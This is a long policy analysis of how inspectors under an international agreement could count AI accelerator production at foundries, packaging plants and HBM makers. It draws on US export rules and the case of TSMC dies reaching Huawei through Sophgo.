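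The rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption. The first relies on the designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Broadcom, and a foundry can accept their datasheets as evidence of TPP and performance density. It can also accept statements from "authorised" designers. This temporary status is for companies based in Taiwan or certain other countries that agree to supply information about themselves and their orders. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. Companies that apply can keep their authorised status for 180 days.

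The other two ways rely on technical checks at the packaging stage. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips also gain transistors over time. Any of 24 approved OSATs can make the same attestation for chips it packages. The original list included Amkor, ASE and Samsung.

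A transistor limit is only a rough substitute for a performance limit. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip, but scaling down the H100 suggests that a specialised design could be one. At 138 million transistors per square millimetre, a die with 30 billion transistors would measure about 217 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density, its TPP would be about 4,200. The chip would fall under 3A090.a because its performance density is more than three times the threshold of 5.92. It would still pass the transistor check, even with HBM attached, and a buyer could connect four of them to get slightly more computing power than one H100.

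The rule also requires foundries to tell BIS every quarter which controlled chips they sold for each authorised designer, with product names and quantities. Foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers, which include the companies responsible for most of the world's accelerators. This exemption makes sense for export control, since BIS wanted to know more about unfamiliar customers. An agreement to limit production would need the same reports without the exemption.

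### From checking the chip to vetting the customer

The rule of 19 November 2026 withdrew the two technical routes for many designers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. The most specific account, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* by the Korean journalist 이형두 (2026), says that attestations by the foundry or an approved OSAT no longer suffice if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. It says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into parts below the transistor limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan.

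Affected designers can still use the first route if they have approved or authorised status. Under the 2025 rule, a Singaporean company can apply for approval, but a company with a Chinese parent can't. In practice, Chinese designers therefore have to get an export licence or use an older process, even for a television chip.

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers may generally continue at 28 and 40 nanometres if their chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Before the change, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese designs and accept those below the limits. It now looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including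 those of overseas subsidiaries. TSMC said it would comply with the new rules but declined to comment on what it called market rumours.

BIS had already taken a similar step for finished chips in May 2026. It confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operate, according to Wise of the law firm Crowell & Moring.

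The scaled-down H100 and the split-chip orders give some support to the view that technical checks during manufacture don't work, but those checks were weak in ways that an agreement could correct. Foundries and OSATs were checking their own paying customers, sometimes without the right to open the design file, and the transistor limit was deliberately crude so that companies could apply it. Government inspectors with access to layouts and test programs would have much better evidence.

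The change probably has more to do with the aim of export controls. To deny chips to China, BIS needs to know who is buying, and a company's ownership may be easier to establish than the performance of an unfinished chip. BIS can also tolerate many false alarms, because refusing harmless phone and television chips mainly hurts Chinese designers and their suppliers. Neither advantage helps much with a worldwide count. Broadcom, for example, is an approved designer that orders both Google's TPUs and its own network chips, so approving the customer does not reveal which wafers contain accelerators.

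Vetting customers also depends on unusual legal powers. The United States applies its rules to factories abroad because they use American technology. CSIS found that no allied country has a meaningful equivalent, but that allies can generally add chips to their own control lists. Taiwan and South Korea might therefore find it easier to adopt a common technical definition than to copy the American system for screening companies.

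Inspectors under a treaty could presume that every large die from an advanced process is part of an accelerator until the designer showed otherwise. They could clear most phone processors quickly based on their size, packaging and lack of HBM. Server processors, network chips and gaming GPUs would need a closer look at the layout and test program. Because a foundry uses the same masks for years, inspectors would need to check each version of a design only once. They could then record the decision against the foundry's product code and count the wafers made under that code.

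## Counting dies at leading-edge foundries

Once inspectors know which of a foundry's product codes belong to accelerators, they can count the dies it makes under each code. Counting earlier in the supply chain is impractical, because an EUV machine or a blank wafer could be used for almost any advanced chip. Counting at the foundry also gives inspectors advance warning, because a wafer takes about half a year to become a finished accelerator.

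Foundries already keep most of the records needed to count dies. The main difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. Yield normally varies by several percentage points, so a dishonest producer could understate it and keep the unreported working dies. A foundry also doesn't always know who will use its dies. TSMC made millions of dies in 2023 and 2024 that ended up in Huawei's accelerators, and this was discovered only when a laboratory took one of the accelerators apart.

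### The steps of a foundry count

The count would begin with a register of every design that the foundry makes on the processes covered by the agreement, including designs that inspectors have cleared. The entry for an accelerator would give its product code, die dimensions, number of dies per wafer and exact process. A label such as "4-nanometre" is too vague. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes four variants of that process, some of which fit more circuitry into the same area than others.

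The register would also list each mask. Foundries often make duplicate masks for high-volume products, and a revised design may reuse some old masks, so one entry per design isn't enough. Lithography machines log which mask they used on which wafer. If a mask appears in these logs but not in the register, inspectors have found an undeclared design. The logs also provide an independent estimate of output. A die as large as the H100's fills most of the area that a machine can expose at once, so each exposure of a given layer prints one die. Exposures will slightly outnumber whole dies because machines also expose incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

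The foundry would then report each lot of wafers as it enters production. From that point, inspectors can keep a running balance, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium:

wafers in progress at the end = wafers in progress at the start + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped

Suppose a plant has 40,000 accelerator wafers in progress on 1 March. During the month it starts 10,000, finishes 9,600 and scraps 150, so it should have 40,250 in progress on 1 April. If it has only 40,050, the missing 200 wafers could carry 12,600 dies of the H100's size. Inspectors could detect this without opening every carrier. If they picked 600 wafers at random from the foundry's list and asked to see the laser-marked identifiers, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing wafer.

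At wafer test, the unit of the count changes from wafers to dies. The foundry would report how many dies on each wafer passed, and at which grade. Grades matter because a faulty die can still be useful. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, but the server version uses at most 132, so a die with a few bad blocks can still become an H100. Dies with more faults may go into cheaper models. An agreement should therefore count a die as good if it would work in any accelerator, even if it fails the test for the product ordered. Some designers send whole wafers to an outside company for testing, and that company would then have to report the dies.

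Foundries sometimes scrap whole wafers after a handling accident or a machine fault. A foundry that falsely reported 1,000 wafers as scrap could keep about 44,000 working dies of the H100's size, assuming a 70% yield. Inspectors would want to read the identifiers on scrapped wafers and then watch the foundry crush the wafers.

Die banks need a separate account. Dies last for years in dry storage, and the designer may own them but keep them in a third company's warehouse. An agreement that counted only finished accelerators would miss these dies until someone packaged them, possibly all at once. The foundry or warehouse would record each deposit and withdrawal, and inspectors would check the stock by sampling, as they would for wafers in progress.

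Dies travel to the packaging plant in trays or on the adhesive film that holds a wafer together during sawing. The foundry would close each container with a numbered, tamper-evident seal and record the product code, quantity and destination. The packaging plant would confirm the seal number and quantity on arrival.

### How yield can hide dies

Outsiders can estimate the number of dies on a wafer from the wafer's diameter *d* and the die's area *A*:

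dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. For a 300-millimetre wafer and the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. Inspectors with access to the wafer map could read the exact number from it.

A batch of 100,000 such wafers carries 6.3 million candidate dies. If 70% of them work, the foundry has 4.4 million good dies, enough for 2.2 million accelerators with two dies each. If it reports a yield of 65%, 315,000 working dies go uncounted, enough for the same number of H100s. Without yield data, Epoch AI's range of 50–85% would leave the number of good dies uncertain by 2.2 million.

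An agreement can't solve this by specifying a fixed yield in advance. Yields usually rise as engineers learn a process, and one faulty machine can lower them for weeks. These changes have a large effect on output. SemiAnalysis forecast that slightly better yields would let the Chinese foundry SMIC make several million of Huawei's Ascend dies with a smaller share of its production capacity.

Inspectors could compare the reported yield with that of other products from the same line. If defects fall at random, the yield of a large die is roughly the yield of a small one raised to the power of the ratio between their areas. So if 95% of a line's 100-square-millimetre phone dies work, 0.95^8.14, or 66%, of its H100-sized dies should work. (The true figure would be higher because of the spare blocks.) But if only 94% of the phone dies work, the prediction drops to 60%. A one-point error in the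 phone-die yield changes the predicted accelerator yield by more than five points, so this comparison would catch only large lies.

Counting the rejects is a much better check. The machine that picks up the working dies leaves the failed ones stuck to the film in their original positions. A photograph of the film therefore shows how many dies the machine took, regardless of the yield the foundry reports. A foundry could still cheat by leaving some working dies on the film and collecting them later, or by filling the gaps with dummies.

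Retesting a sample of rejects would expose both tricks. In the example above, a foundry with a true yield of 70% and a reported yield of 65% would have 35 supposed rejects for every 100 dies, and 5 of them would work. A random sample of 30 would include at least one working die about 99% of the time. Dummies would fail the test, but they wouldn't show the faults recorded in the wafer map. The test requires specialised equipment and the designer's test program, so inspectors could watch the foundry's staff run it and then watch them destroy the remaining rejects.

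These checks could probably reduce the error from several percentage points to well under one, but they remain untested in a working foundry. They also require access to the dicing site, which may be a packaging plant in another country. Inspectors could also look for a shortfall by comparing the number of dies with the number of finished packages.

### What inspectors need to see

For these checks, inspectors would need the production log, the wafer test results and cameras where wafers enter and leave the line. They would also need the right to choose wafers, masks and scrap at random. They would need a design's layout and test program only when that design enters the register.

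Inspectors can count dies without seeing machine settings, chemical recipes or prices, which are much of what a foundry most wants to protect. Inspectors could work with product codes instead of product names once they have classified a design. Yield is harder to protect, because anyone who knows the number of wafers and good dies can calculate it. The inspectorate could keep yield from competitors by publishing only combined totals for several plants.

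The foundry could also keep detailed records on its own computers. Each day it would send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of those records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. When inspectors later asked for the records of a sample of lots, they could check them against the hash. This would reveal later changes but not entries that were false when first recorded, so it wouldn't replace the physical checks.

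Scher and Thiergart propose a broader system in which companies at key points in the supply chain would register their plants with a central verifier and document each transfer and period of storage. Inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories to confirm that each plant has the capacity it claims and isn't making or distributing chips without authorisation. They would also check that new chips contain any control mechanisms the agreement requires, because a government might try to insert a backdoor during production.

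Scher and Thiergart expect new accelerators to be easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. They think tracking chips and critical components, such as EUV machines, would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. That would change if other ways of making chips became viable, which they find particularly worrying if highly capable AI helps develop them.

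Their proposal assumes that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. A foundry acting alone would struggle to keep false records alongside the real ones, because its engineers need accurate logs to trace defects, but a government could order it to do so and help keep the scheme secret. Interviews with employees would then be especially valuable, since many people would have to handle the undeclared wafers. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production.

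Foundries already file a simpler version of this in their quarterly sales reports for "authorised" designers. BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025) requires these reports within 30 days of the end of each quarter, with a form giving the results of the foundry's checks on the customer. But it doesn't require data on wafer starts, scrap or stocks, so BIS can't use the reports to check whether the quantities add up. A treaty could adopt the same format and add the missing items.

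### The plants and the five tests

Foundries don't publish which plant makes each customer's dies, so a list of relevant sites can only be approximate. Outside China, three companies have the necessary processes:

| Company | Sites with advanced logic lines | Role in accelerator production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Taichung in Taiwan; Phoenix, Arizona | Makes most of the world's accelerator dies. Tainan is the main site for 3- and 5-nanometre processes, and Phoenix makes Nvidia's Blackwell dies. |
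| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in South Korea; Taylor, Texas (new) | Serves smaller designers, such as South Korea's Rebellions. Tesla has ordered AI chips from Taylor. |
| Intel | Chandler, Arizona; Hillsboro, Oregon; Leixlip, Ireland | Makes mainly its own processors. TSMC makes the dies for Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator. |

The total is 11 sites, including Taylor, consistent with Scher and Thiergart's figure of fewer than 20. Some sites have several large factory buildings, so the inspectorate would need more than 11 teams. Tainan and Phoenix probably account for most of the dies that inspectors would have to count in 2026. Hsinchu and Kaohsiung will become more important as designers move to the 2-nanometre process, which AMD has already chosen for its newest accelerators. TSMC's expansion plans will add more sites.

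Leading-edge foundries are much less AI-specific than packaging or HBM. For counting, this mostly means extra work at the start, when inspectors have to register and clear the phone, PC and network chips. Afterwards they can concentrate on the accelerator codes and make occasional checks on the rest. Inspectors can do some of these checks by eye, because a finished wafer of H100s carries about 63 large rectangular dies, while a wafer of phone processors carries several hundred small ones.

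Public data are too poor for enforcement, but with access to company records and rejects, observability is very good.

Chip designers can't easily switch foundries, because moving from TSMC to Samsung or Intel means adapting the chip to a different process, which typically takes more than a year. This makes the foundry a good place to cap accelerators as well as count them. Governments could limit how many wafers a foundry starts under each accelerator code, and inspectors would have months to react to a violation before anyone could use the chips. A limit on wafers alone would loosen over time, because yields improve and each new generation gets more computing power from the same area of silicon.

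Foundries can also deny access by refusing a customer's orders, provided that they know who the customer is.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator until American export restrictions stopped it in 2020. In 2023 and 2024, the Chinese design company Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products. The dies went to Huawei, which used them in its newer Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, according to a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo denied any links to Huawei.

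TechInsights examined an Ascend 910B and concluded in October 2024 that TSMC had made the main die, which earlier reports had attributed to SMIC. The design closely resembled the old Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

That same month, TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, according to its annual report for 2024. The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made phone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC responded that it had a "robust and comprehensive" system for complying with export rules (Taipei Times, 2024).

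Neither TSMC nor the US government has published how many Ascend dies Huawei got from TSMC, and estimates differ widely. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's stockpile at over 2.9 million dies, The Decoder reported. AI policy researcher Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested, which gives the die area as 665 square millimetres.

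Uncertainty about yield could explain the whole difference. SemiAnalysis, cited in the committee's letter, values Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million. At about $10,000 per wafer, a common estimate for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, that would be 50,000 wafers. The formula gives 80 candidate dies of this size per wafer, or 4 million in total. Yields of 50–85% would leave 2.0 to 3.4 million working dies, a range that includes all the published estimates. TSMC's records would presumably give a far more precise number.

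The number of accelerators is even less certain. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so 2 million dies could make at most 1 million accelerators. CSIS concluded that Huawei could make about 750,000, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, presumably because some would fail during packaging. The dies have also served as a large stockpile. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. Even if each had used two dies, a stock of 2.9 million would have lasted more than a year and a half at that rate.

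The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. In a related rule, BIS added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore to its trade blacklist. TSMC cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and the committee still described the penalty as potential in its August 2026 letter.

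The new rule set out which chips foundries should treat as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had reopened the loophole Huawei used, and asked for all the quarterly foundry reports since the announcement. The House committee's chairman was also worried about the legal ambiguity, but wrote that TSMC and other foundries had, to his knowledge, continued to follow the rule.

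In November 2026, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. It now relies on licence requirements for particular countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Foundries still have to find out who is really behind an order, which TSMC failed to do in 2023. TSMC states in its annual report for 2024 that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, and that it therefore can't fully ensure that they don't reach the wrong buyer.

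A production count would have been less vulnerable to this deception, because it doesn't depend on the customer's identity. Inspectors who examined Sophgo's design would have found a very large die with connections for HBM and classified it as an accelerator. TSMC probably also had the files for the original Ascend 910, which would have revealed the resemblance. All of Sophgo's wafers would have entered the world total while still in production. The packaging plant would then have had to confirm that the sealed containers arrived, and a missing confirmation would have alerted inspectors within weeks. But inspectors would have needed access to warehouses and packaging plants in China to find out what happened to the dies after that.

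## Counting finished accelerators at advanced packaging plants

An agreement would limit accelerators, but counting at the foundry gives only the number of working dies. The advanced packaging plant turns those dies into accelerators by joining them with HBM stacks into single units. Each product has a fixed parts list. Nvidia's B300, for example, always has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. By the end of final test, the manufacturer has also settled which product each die will become, such as an H100 or an H20. Inspectors can then count accelerators one by one, without estimating a yield.

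### Following the parts through the plant

The count would start when the plant checked the seals on arriving containers and recorded the dies and HBM stacks in its inventory by product code. The plant would also report how many interposer wafers it used. TSMC makes these itself, so inspectors would have to take the number from its production log instead of a supplier's invoice.

The plant already logs which parts go into which package. Inspectors could use this log to check that the parts balance:

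processor dies received = dies in finished packages + dies in rejects + increase in stock

The same equation applies to HBM stacks.

Final test often takes place at another company, so the inspectorate should finalise the count only after the tester reports the result. It would then register each package that passed, with its serial number, product code and TPP. A cheater could copy a serial number onto another package, but a secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is much harder to copy. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had such a key since the H100, so that customers can check that their hardware is genuine. The inspectorate could record the matching public key for each accelerator and use it to detect duplicates.

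### From interposer wafers to accelerators

Nvidia doesn't publish how many B300s fit on an interposer wafer. Epoch AI estimates such figures by laying out the processor dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres per stack, and calculating how many of the resulting interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Each of the B300's two dies is close to 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest size a lithography machine can expose, so together they cover about 52 by 33 millimetres. Four memory stacks along each long side bring the total to 52 by 55. With narrow gaps between the parts, the interposer would measure roughly 54 by 57 millimetres, and 16 fit on a wafer.

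The remaining figure is the packaging yield. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that it had passed 98%. For a batch of 10,000 wafers, the calculation is:

10,000 wafers × 16 packages × 0.98 = 156,800 accelerators

If inspectors knew only that the yield was between 95% and 99%, their estimate would range from 152,000 to 158,400, a spread of about 4%, compared with 70% for processor wafers. But inspectors have to know which product is on the wafer. By the same method, about 27 of the H100's smaller interposers fit on a wafer, so 10,000 wafers of unknown type could mean 160,000 or 270,000 packages.

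To hide 1,000 of these B300s, the plant would have to explain what happened to 2,000 processor dies, 8,000 HBM stacks and about 63 interposer wafers. Its easiest excuse would be to report the accelerators as rejects. This would raise the reject rate only from 2.0% to 2.6%, which could easily be normal variation, so inspectors would have to examine the rejects, as they would at the foundry.

Inspecting the rejected packages would be practical because there would be few of them. The batch would produce 3,200 genuine rejects, whereas a foundry with a 70% yield would discard about 137,000 dies to supply the same accelerators. If the plant hid 1,000 working packages among the rejects, they would make up almost a quarter of the pile, and a random sample of 20 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Inspectors could x-ray other rejects to check that they contained real dies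 and memory, then watch the plant crush the whole pile.

### TSMC's plants and capacity

TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to investors' estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). At 16 packages per wafer, that would be enough for about 2 million B300s a month. Actual output is lower because the lines also package other products and some accelerators are larger. Even so, the inspectorate would need to register serial numbers automatically.

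Outsiders have found TSMC's capacity hard to predict. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. DIGITIMES later forecast 88,000. The latest estimate is about 50% higher than either. TSMC itself gives only growth rates, such as more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold over the period. It has also reportedly imposed a gag order on the supply chain for its next packaging method (Chen, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, 2026).

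Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) lists 11 TSMC advanced packaging facilities in Taiwan: four in Tainan, three in Zhunan, and one each in Hsinchu, Longtan, Taichung and Chiayi. One Tainan plant, AP8, was expected to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, or about 30% of TSMC's total. Some of the other facilities may have little to do with accelerators. For example, a new building in Chiayi was due to start with a different kind of packaging for iPhone processors, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026). Inspectors would have to visit every site at least once to find out which lines could package accelerators.

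### Orders moving to other companies

TSMC can't meet demand for advanced packaging. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Asked about Intel's competing method, he welcomed it, because customers who can get packaging elsewhere will buy more of TSMC's wafers, which are most of its business. TSMC therefore has little commercial reason to resist other companies taking on packaging.

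OSATs such as Amkor and SPIL have taken some of the overflow. TrendForce's June estimate includes another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month from them, so an agreement that covered only TSMC would miss a quarter to a third of the industry's capacity. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) forecasts that the Taiwanese companies ASE and SPIL will overtake their American rival Amkor in capacity in 2027.

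| Company | Main locations | Role in accelerator packaging |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Six cities and towns in Taiwan; Arizona (planned) | Packages most of the world's accelerators with CoWoS |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Kaohsiung, Taichung and elsewhere in Taiwan | CoWoS-like lines for accelerators and server processors |
| Amkor | South Korea; Arizona (under construction) | Similar lines, including work for Nvidia |
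| Intel | New Mexico; Malaysia | Its own method, EMIB, mainly attractive for cloud companies' chips |

The overflow makes the OSATs' lines less AI-specific. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC gives accelerators priority, so makers of server processors are turning to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. TSMC's own lines may also become more mixed. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that support AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. Packaging would probably still be much more AI-specific than leading-edge wafer production, and inspectors can tell most server processors from accelerators because the processors lack HBM.

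The greater danger is that a plant might package accelerators without the inspectorate knowing. The foundry count greatly reduces this risk, because the foundry has to record where it sends each container of accelerator dies. Any plant that received one would have to join the system, whatever company owned it. Inspectors would then have to cover more sites and deal with more governments as orders spread, but the count would have no gap. Without a foundry count, inspectors would have to find new packaging plants themselves, and the spread of orders would be a serious weakness. Dies from a foundry outside the agreement would create the same problem.

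Every location in the table is under the legal authority of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Malaysia, and most of the capacity is under Taiwan's.

### Panels, bridges and stacked dies

New packaging methods are a bigger problem for counting interposer wafers than for counting finished packages. Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) has no full interposer. It connects neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon placed in the substrate under their adjacent edges, so a limit on interposer wafers wouldn't cover it. Cloud companies are considering EMIB for their own accelerators because these need ever larger packages, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025).

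TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), replaces round wafers with square panels measuring 310 by 310 millimetres. A panel has 36% more area than a wafer, and rectangular packages waste less space on it. By the same geometry as before, a panel would hold 25 packages of the B300's size, compared with 16 on a wafer. The gain is greater for the very large packages that TSMC expects to make. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that nine to twelve of these would fit on a panel, compared with four on a wafer. A quota that counted each panel as one wafer could therefore allow more than twice as many accelerators.

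TrendForce (2026) expects panel-based CoPoS packaging to enter pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, although Tom's Hardware places it in the 2030s. I-Connect007 reports that TrendForce predicted in September 2026 that CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS used for Blackwell, would remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028. An inspectorate starting work now would have about two years before panels mattered much.

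Stacking processor dies changes the count of parts. AMD's MI300X already has compute dies on top of larger base dies, and Nvidia plans to use TSMC's stacking technology, SoIC, for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. TSMC expects its SoIC capacity to grow by 90% a year from 2022 to 2027. The stacking can happen at a different plant from the CoWoS step, which would then receive several dies as one part. Inspectors at the CoWoS plant couldn't see the lower dies from above, so the stacking plant would have to report what it joined, and inspectors could x-ray a sample.

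The count of finished units can also become ambiguous. TSMC's planned SoW-X platform supports up to 16 of the largest possible dies and 80 HBM4 stacks in one assembly, according to I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore*. That equals the large processor dies in eight B300s and the memory stacks in ten B300s. If a cap counted the assembly as one accelerator, designers would have a strong incentive to build all their accelerators that way. The register should therefore record the dies, memory and TPP of each package, and a cap should apply to the totals.

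### How quickly companies can add packaging

TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity quickly by converting an existing building. It bought the building, AP8, from the display maker Innolux in August 2024 for about $530 million. It planned to start small-scale production by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase, and to pass 40,000 wafers a month about a year after that. In Chiayi, TSMC began installing equipment in one building in the second half of 2025 and expected production in 2026. An archaeological find delayed work on the building next to it.

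Waiting for machines can take up much of this time. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that TSMC's suppliers were quoting waits of at least seven to nine months in July 2026. New companies and new locations take longer. Amkor's Arizona plant was already under construction in December 2025, but production was not due to start until 2028 (TrendForce, 2025).

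Wei said developing a new leading-edge process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. That estimate isn't quite comparable to the time AP8 took, because it includes inventing the process, while AP8 uses a method TSMC already knew. A company without that experience would need longer than TSMC did. Even TSMC had poor yields when it introduced CoWoS-L for Blackwell, until a design change largely solved the problem in late 2024. A newcomer with a yield of 70% would destroy three of every ten sets of expensive dies and memory.

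Packaging also costs less. TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, with 70–80% for advanced processes and 10–20% for packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. Packaging would therefore receive at most about $13 billion, and advanced processes at least $42 billion. Epoch AI estimates that customers pay $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, or about $1,100 per working B300. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which would add about $220 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Designers could therefore afford to pay several times the current price for packaging capacity outside a cap.

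### Packaging as a limit on output

Packaging shortages have limited accelerator production only temporarily, so governments can't rely on them to hold it down. The shortage of late 2024 and early 2025 eased as TSMC added lines, and memory then became the main constraint. By mid-2026, packaging was short again. TrendForce reported in June that demand exceeded supply by about 20% and that the gap would narrow to 10% by the end of the year. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) forecast that the shortage would start easing by 2027, as TSMC increased its capacity by more than 60% and other companies took more orders.

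An agreement could set each designer a quota of finished packages, measured by total TPP. Packaging plants would be a good place to enforce it because their counts are exact and they could stop work on a product when its quota ran out. But if foundries and memory makers kept producing, dies and HBM would pile up in storage. A government that left the agreement could then package them as fast as its packaging lines allowed, with the first accelerators ready in about eight weeks. A quota on packages therefore needs a matching limit on wafer starts, or at least on stocks of unpackaged dies.

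Denying a country access to advanced packaging is a poor way to hold it back for long, because at least four companies offer suitable methods and China's packaging companies are developing their own. A country with enough dies and memory could probably build a basic plant within two or three years, though it would waste many parts while learning. Refusing to sell it dies or memory would hold it back for longer.

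## Counting and rationing high-bandwidth memory

Inspectors at foundries and packaging plants have to work out which designs are accelerators. Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) requires less of this work because HBM is a standard part that goes mostly into accelerators. Governments would not need to see any accelerator's design to count or limit the HBM stacks that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron ship. But an HBM count would miss the accelerators that use other kinds of memory.

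### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs, but its dies have their own layout and masks. Each die contains thousands of through-silicon vias, copper-filled holes that carry signals and power through the stack. The memory maker etches and fills these holes before it finishes the wafer's wiring. It later grinds the wafer to a thickness of a few hundredths of a millimetre, which exposes the copper on the back.

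The stack sits on a base die, which connects it to the processor. SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes its own. Micron has partnered with TSMC on the base die for the next version, HBM4E, which customers will be able to customize, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Each stack has exactly one base die, so inspectors at TSMC could get an independent figure for how many stacks its customers can build.

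The maker then bonds 8 or 12 memory dies on top of the base die and tests the stack at working speed and temperature. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks will work.

Inspectors could recognise HBM during wafer production from its masks and the pattern of copper-filled holes. Some large server memory modules also use stacked dies with such holes, but an ordinary memory die has only 4 to 32 data lines, compared with 1,024 or 2,048 for an HBM stack. A maker has little reason to start an HBM wafer for any other purpose, because the dies don't fit ordinary memory modules.

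BIS adopted a simple test for finished stacks when it restricted HBM exports in December 2024. It divides the memory's bandwidth by its area and controls anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 gigabytes per second from 121 square millimetres, or about 10 per square millimetre. The figure for a fast graphics memory chip is about 0.8. The gap between HBM and graphics memory is far wider than the one between accelerators and large gaming GPUs, so a supplier would struggle to design HBM that stays just under the limit.

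Counting finished stacks is easier than counting memory wafers, because inspectors who counted wafers would need to know the yield and the number of layers per stack to work out how many stacks the wafers would make. A wafer has room for about 520 memory dies of 121 square millimetres, by the formula used for processor dies. That is enough for 43 stacks of 12 layers or 65 stacks of 8 layers, before any losses.

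### Converting stacks into accelerators

The number of accelerators that a batch of stacks can supply is:

accelerators = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

The number of stacks per accelerator causes far more error than packaging yield does, as three current products show. The last two columns ignore packaging losses.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Total memory (GB) | TPP | Accelerators from 1 million stacks | Their computing power (H100-equivalents) |
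|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 288 | 140,000 | 125,000 | 1.1 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 192 | 36,900 | 125,000 | 290,000 |
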